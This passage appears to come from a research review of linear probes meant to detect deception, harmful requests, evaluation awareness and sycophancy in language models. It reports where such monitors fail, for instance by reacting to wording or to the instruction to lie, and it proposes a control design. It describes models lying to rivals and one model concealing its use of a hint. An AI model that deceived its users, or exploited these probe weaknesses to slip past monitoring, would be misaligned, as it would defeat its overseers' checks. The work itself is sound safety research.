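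To separate the labels, Jayabahu used a game in which the model knows a secret value and may be told to lie about it to a rival. In one experiment, the inserted replies stated no value, so none was a lie. The probes still distinguished prompts that told the model to lie from those that didn't, with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000. On new rounds of the game with new wordings, the AUROCs fell to between 0.66 and 0.95, although these probes also had fewer training examples.

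Another experiment used only answers the model itself gave after being told to deceive. A probe for lying should separate its lies from the answers where it disobeyed and told the truth. Only two of the five wordings produced enough of both kinds of answer, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. The probes therefore detected the instruction much more reliably than the lie.

The remedy is to train on examples in which the possible explanations disagree. Jayabahu trained probes to read a secret value from a Gemma model that had learned to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. With allies, the true value and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained only on allies could learn either. That probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, ranking almost every case backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. However, this second probe had about twice as many training examples,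 and it may have read a copy of the input, since the prompt stated the value.

### Probes for harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that classify requests as harmful or harmless. They trained the probes on the vector at each request's last token, usually from the last layer, in several sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Each training set combined one collection of harmful requests with one of ordinary instructions or questions.

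The probes classified held-out requests from the same collections with more than 98% accuracy. But a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words or short word sequences, reached 84% to 100% on the same task, and usually more than 95%. The datasets can therefore be separated by wording, but the probes may not be relying on it.

The probes were much less accurate on new collections. A Llama-3.1-8B probe that scored 99.5% on its own data detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, though it correctly classified 86.0% of a new set of harmless requests. Across all the models, the probes detected between 0% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in these two collections, so they classified most of them as harmless.

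To test the role of wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase the cleaned requests to change the structure too. The correct label for both new versions is "harmless". These are the results for probes trained on AdvBench and the Alpaca instructions:

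| Accuracy | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe flagged about 79% of the cleaned requests as harmful. A probe that relied on words such as "bomb" should have classified them as harmless, because those words were gone. These errors suggest that the probe relied more on the structure of the request, such as "How to make a", than on the default meaning of a dangerous word.

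The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret because the probes tend to classify unfamiliar requests as harmless, which is the correct label here. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests as well would show whether the probes can still detect harm when the structure changes.

Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these requests. The researchers attribute this to trigger words, but the example is also structured like a harmful request, so both the words and the structure could contribute.

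Probes on the first layer were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, so the last token and a rough summary of the preceding words are apparently enough to separate the collections. When asked directly, the models classified the original requests with 96.5% to 100% accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes don't use that knowledge. But the models' answers could also rely on wording, and the comparison doesn't include the cleaned requests.

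### Controlling for format and wording

Probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test, have a similar problem. Test questions often have a fixed format, such as multiple choice, while real users write more freely. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose in Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting real users' requests as benchmark questions and using the openings of dialogues from a conversation test as informal test prompts.

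| Prompts classified as tests | Standard training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and its output depended almost entirely on format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

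Training on all four groups fixed most of the errors, but this doesn't prove the new probe detects purpose. All the informal test prompts came from one dataset, which also supplied the training examples, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset. Testing it on informal prompts from another source would help show whether it had.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which controls for more of the wording. But one prompt in each pair still has wording that suggests a test, such as an explicit mention of a benchmark, so the probe could be detecting that wording.

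*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests probes against the model's behavior, specifically whether it emits a particular marker. Directions from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks, and the best trained probe reached 0.661. One contrast direction scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have been misleading.

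A text-only classifier can show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from wording. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares such a classifier with a probe on sycophantic replies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The classifier, based on word counts, came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC for Gemma and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama.

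*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. This is a useful minimum requirement, but a stronger text classifier might match the probe. The comparison also uses the probe's best layer, which gives the probe an advantage.

Probes can do better than text classifiers when a request's wording is misleading. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted three properties of the capabilities that a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes got all three properties right 60.45% of the time, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for three text-based methods. The result shows that a probe isn't limited to surface wording, though these aren't deception probes.

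### A control design for a deception probe

A fixed-token contrast for deception needs texts in which the same words are sometimes true and sometimes false. For example, a note can say that a key is in the red box or that it is in the blue box. Someone who hasn't seen the note asks where the key is, and the model replies with one of the two boxes. Combining each note with each reply gives four texts, none of which mentions lying. The researcher reads the probe at the full stop that ends the reply.

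If $r_{nb}$ is the reading when the note names box $n$ and the reply names box $b$, the effect of a false reply is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{\text{red,blue}} + r_{\text{blue,red}}) - (r_{\text{red,red}} + r_{\text{blue,blue}})\big]$$

The separate contributions of the note and the reply cancel, so $D$ is zero unless the probe responds to their combination. But if every note said which box the key is in, true replies would always repeat the colour in the note, and the probe might detect that repetition. Half of the notes should therefore say which of the two boxes the key is *not* in.

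Two more conditions help identify what the probe responds to. In one, the text mentions lying but the reply is true. In the other, the reply is false, but it is a line in a play and everyone involved knows that. The play condition also needs a version with a true line, because the probe might be responding to the play rather than to the false reply.

| If the probe responds to | True reply, lying mentioned | False line in a play | Lie, lying not mentioned |
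|---|---|---|---|
| Words about lying | High | Low | Low |
| False statements | Low | High | High |
| Deceiving somebody | Low | Low | High |

For the word-disjoint split, a probe trained on texts about keys and boxes should also work on texts about trains and platforms. The test texts should contain no words about deception, because a probe that relies on individual words could still transfer from "deceptive" to "dishonest".

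A clearly positive $D$ on these texts and a low reading for the play would be good evidence that the Apollo probe detects the act of deceiving. A $D$ near zero and a high reading whenever lying is mentioned would support the explanation that the probe responds to words about lying. If both readings are low, the probe may not transfer to these texts. Training a new probe on the keys and testing it on the trains would show whether the model's vectors contain the information.

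These replies are inserted, so the model hasn't chosen to lie. A further test would give the model a reason to lie and sample many replies to the same prompt. As Jayabahu points out, the text before the reply is identical in every sample, and so are the vectors. No probe applied there could separate future lies from future truths, so the researcher has to apply it after the reply, at a token that is the same in every case.

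*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes an example of such a reading. A large Qwen model used a hint about the answer to a question and didn't mention it in its visible answer. The researchers then added a follow-up question and the reply "Yes.", which was true in one conversation and a lie in another. They scored each conversation and subtracted its score with "No." as the reply instead, which removes anything that affects both scores equally. The lie scored higher than all 197 honest cases for that model, and the true reply scored lower than all 197 deceptive ones. "Yes." alone can't explain the difference, but this is one illustrative pair, and the deceptive conversation also contained an argument for a wrong answer.

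Sampling also requires a model that sometimes tells the truth when it has a reason to lie. If it lies at rate $p$ and the researcher needs at least $m$ truthful replies, the number of samples should be about

$$N \ge \frac{m}{1-p}$$

For 25 truthful replies from a model that lies 99% of the time, that means 2,500 samples.

### When a word-driven probe is enough

A monitor can rely on words that reliably accompany a behaviour, without detecting the behaviour itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for classifiers that detect toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) from words and word pairs alone. Slurs and common attack phrases are useful evidence, and a developer may accept some false alarms if a person or a slower system reviews them. For sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" matter, the word-based classifier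 scored 0.83 and a probe scored 0.97.

A probe used as a monitor needs testing on the kind of text it will encounter, because the relation between wording and behaviour can change. It should also be compared with a good text classifier, which may do the same job without access to the model's vectors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), for example, compares text classifiers based on words, word pairs and short character sequences, and uses the best as its baseline for unsafe prompts.

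A probe for deception is less likely to rely on individual words than a probe for toxic language, because the same words can be a lie or the truth. "It's in the red box" can be either, depending only on the facts and the listener's situation.
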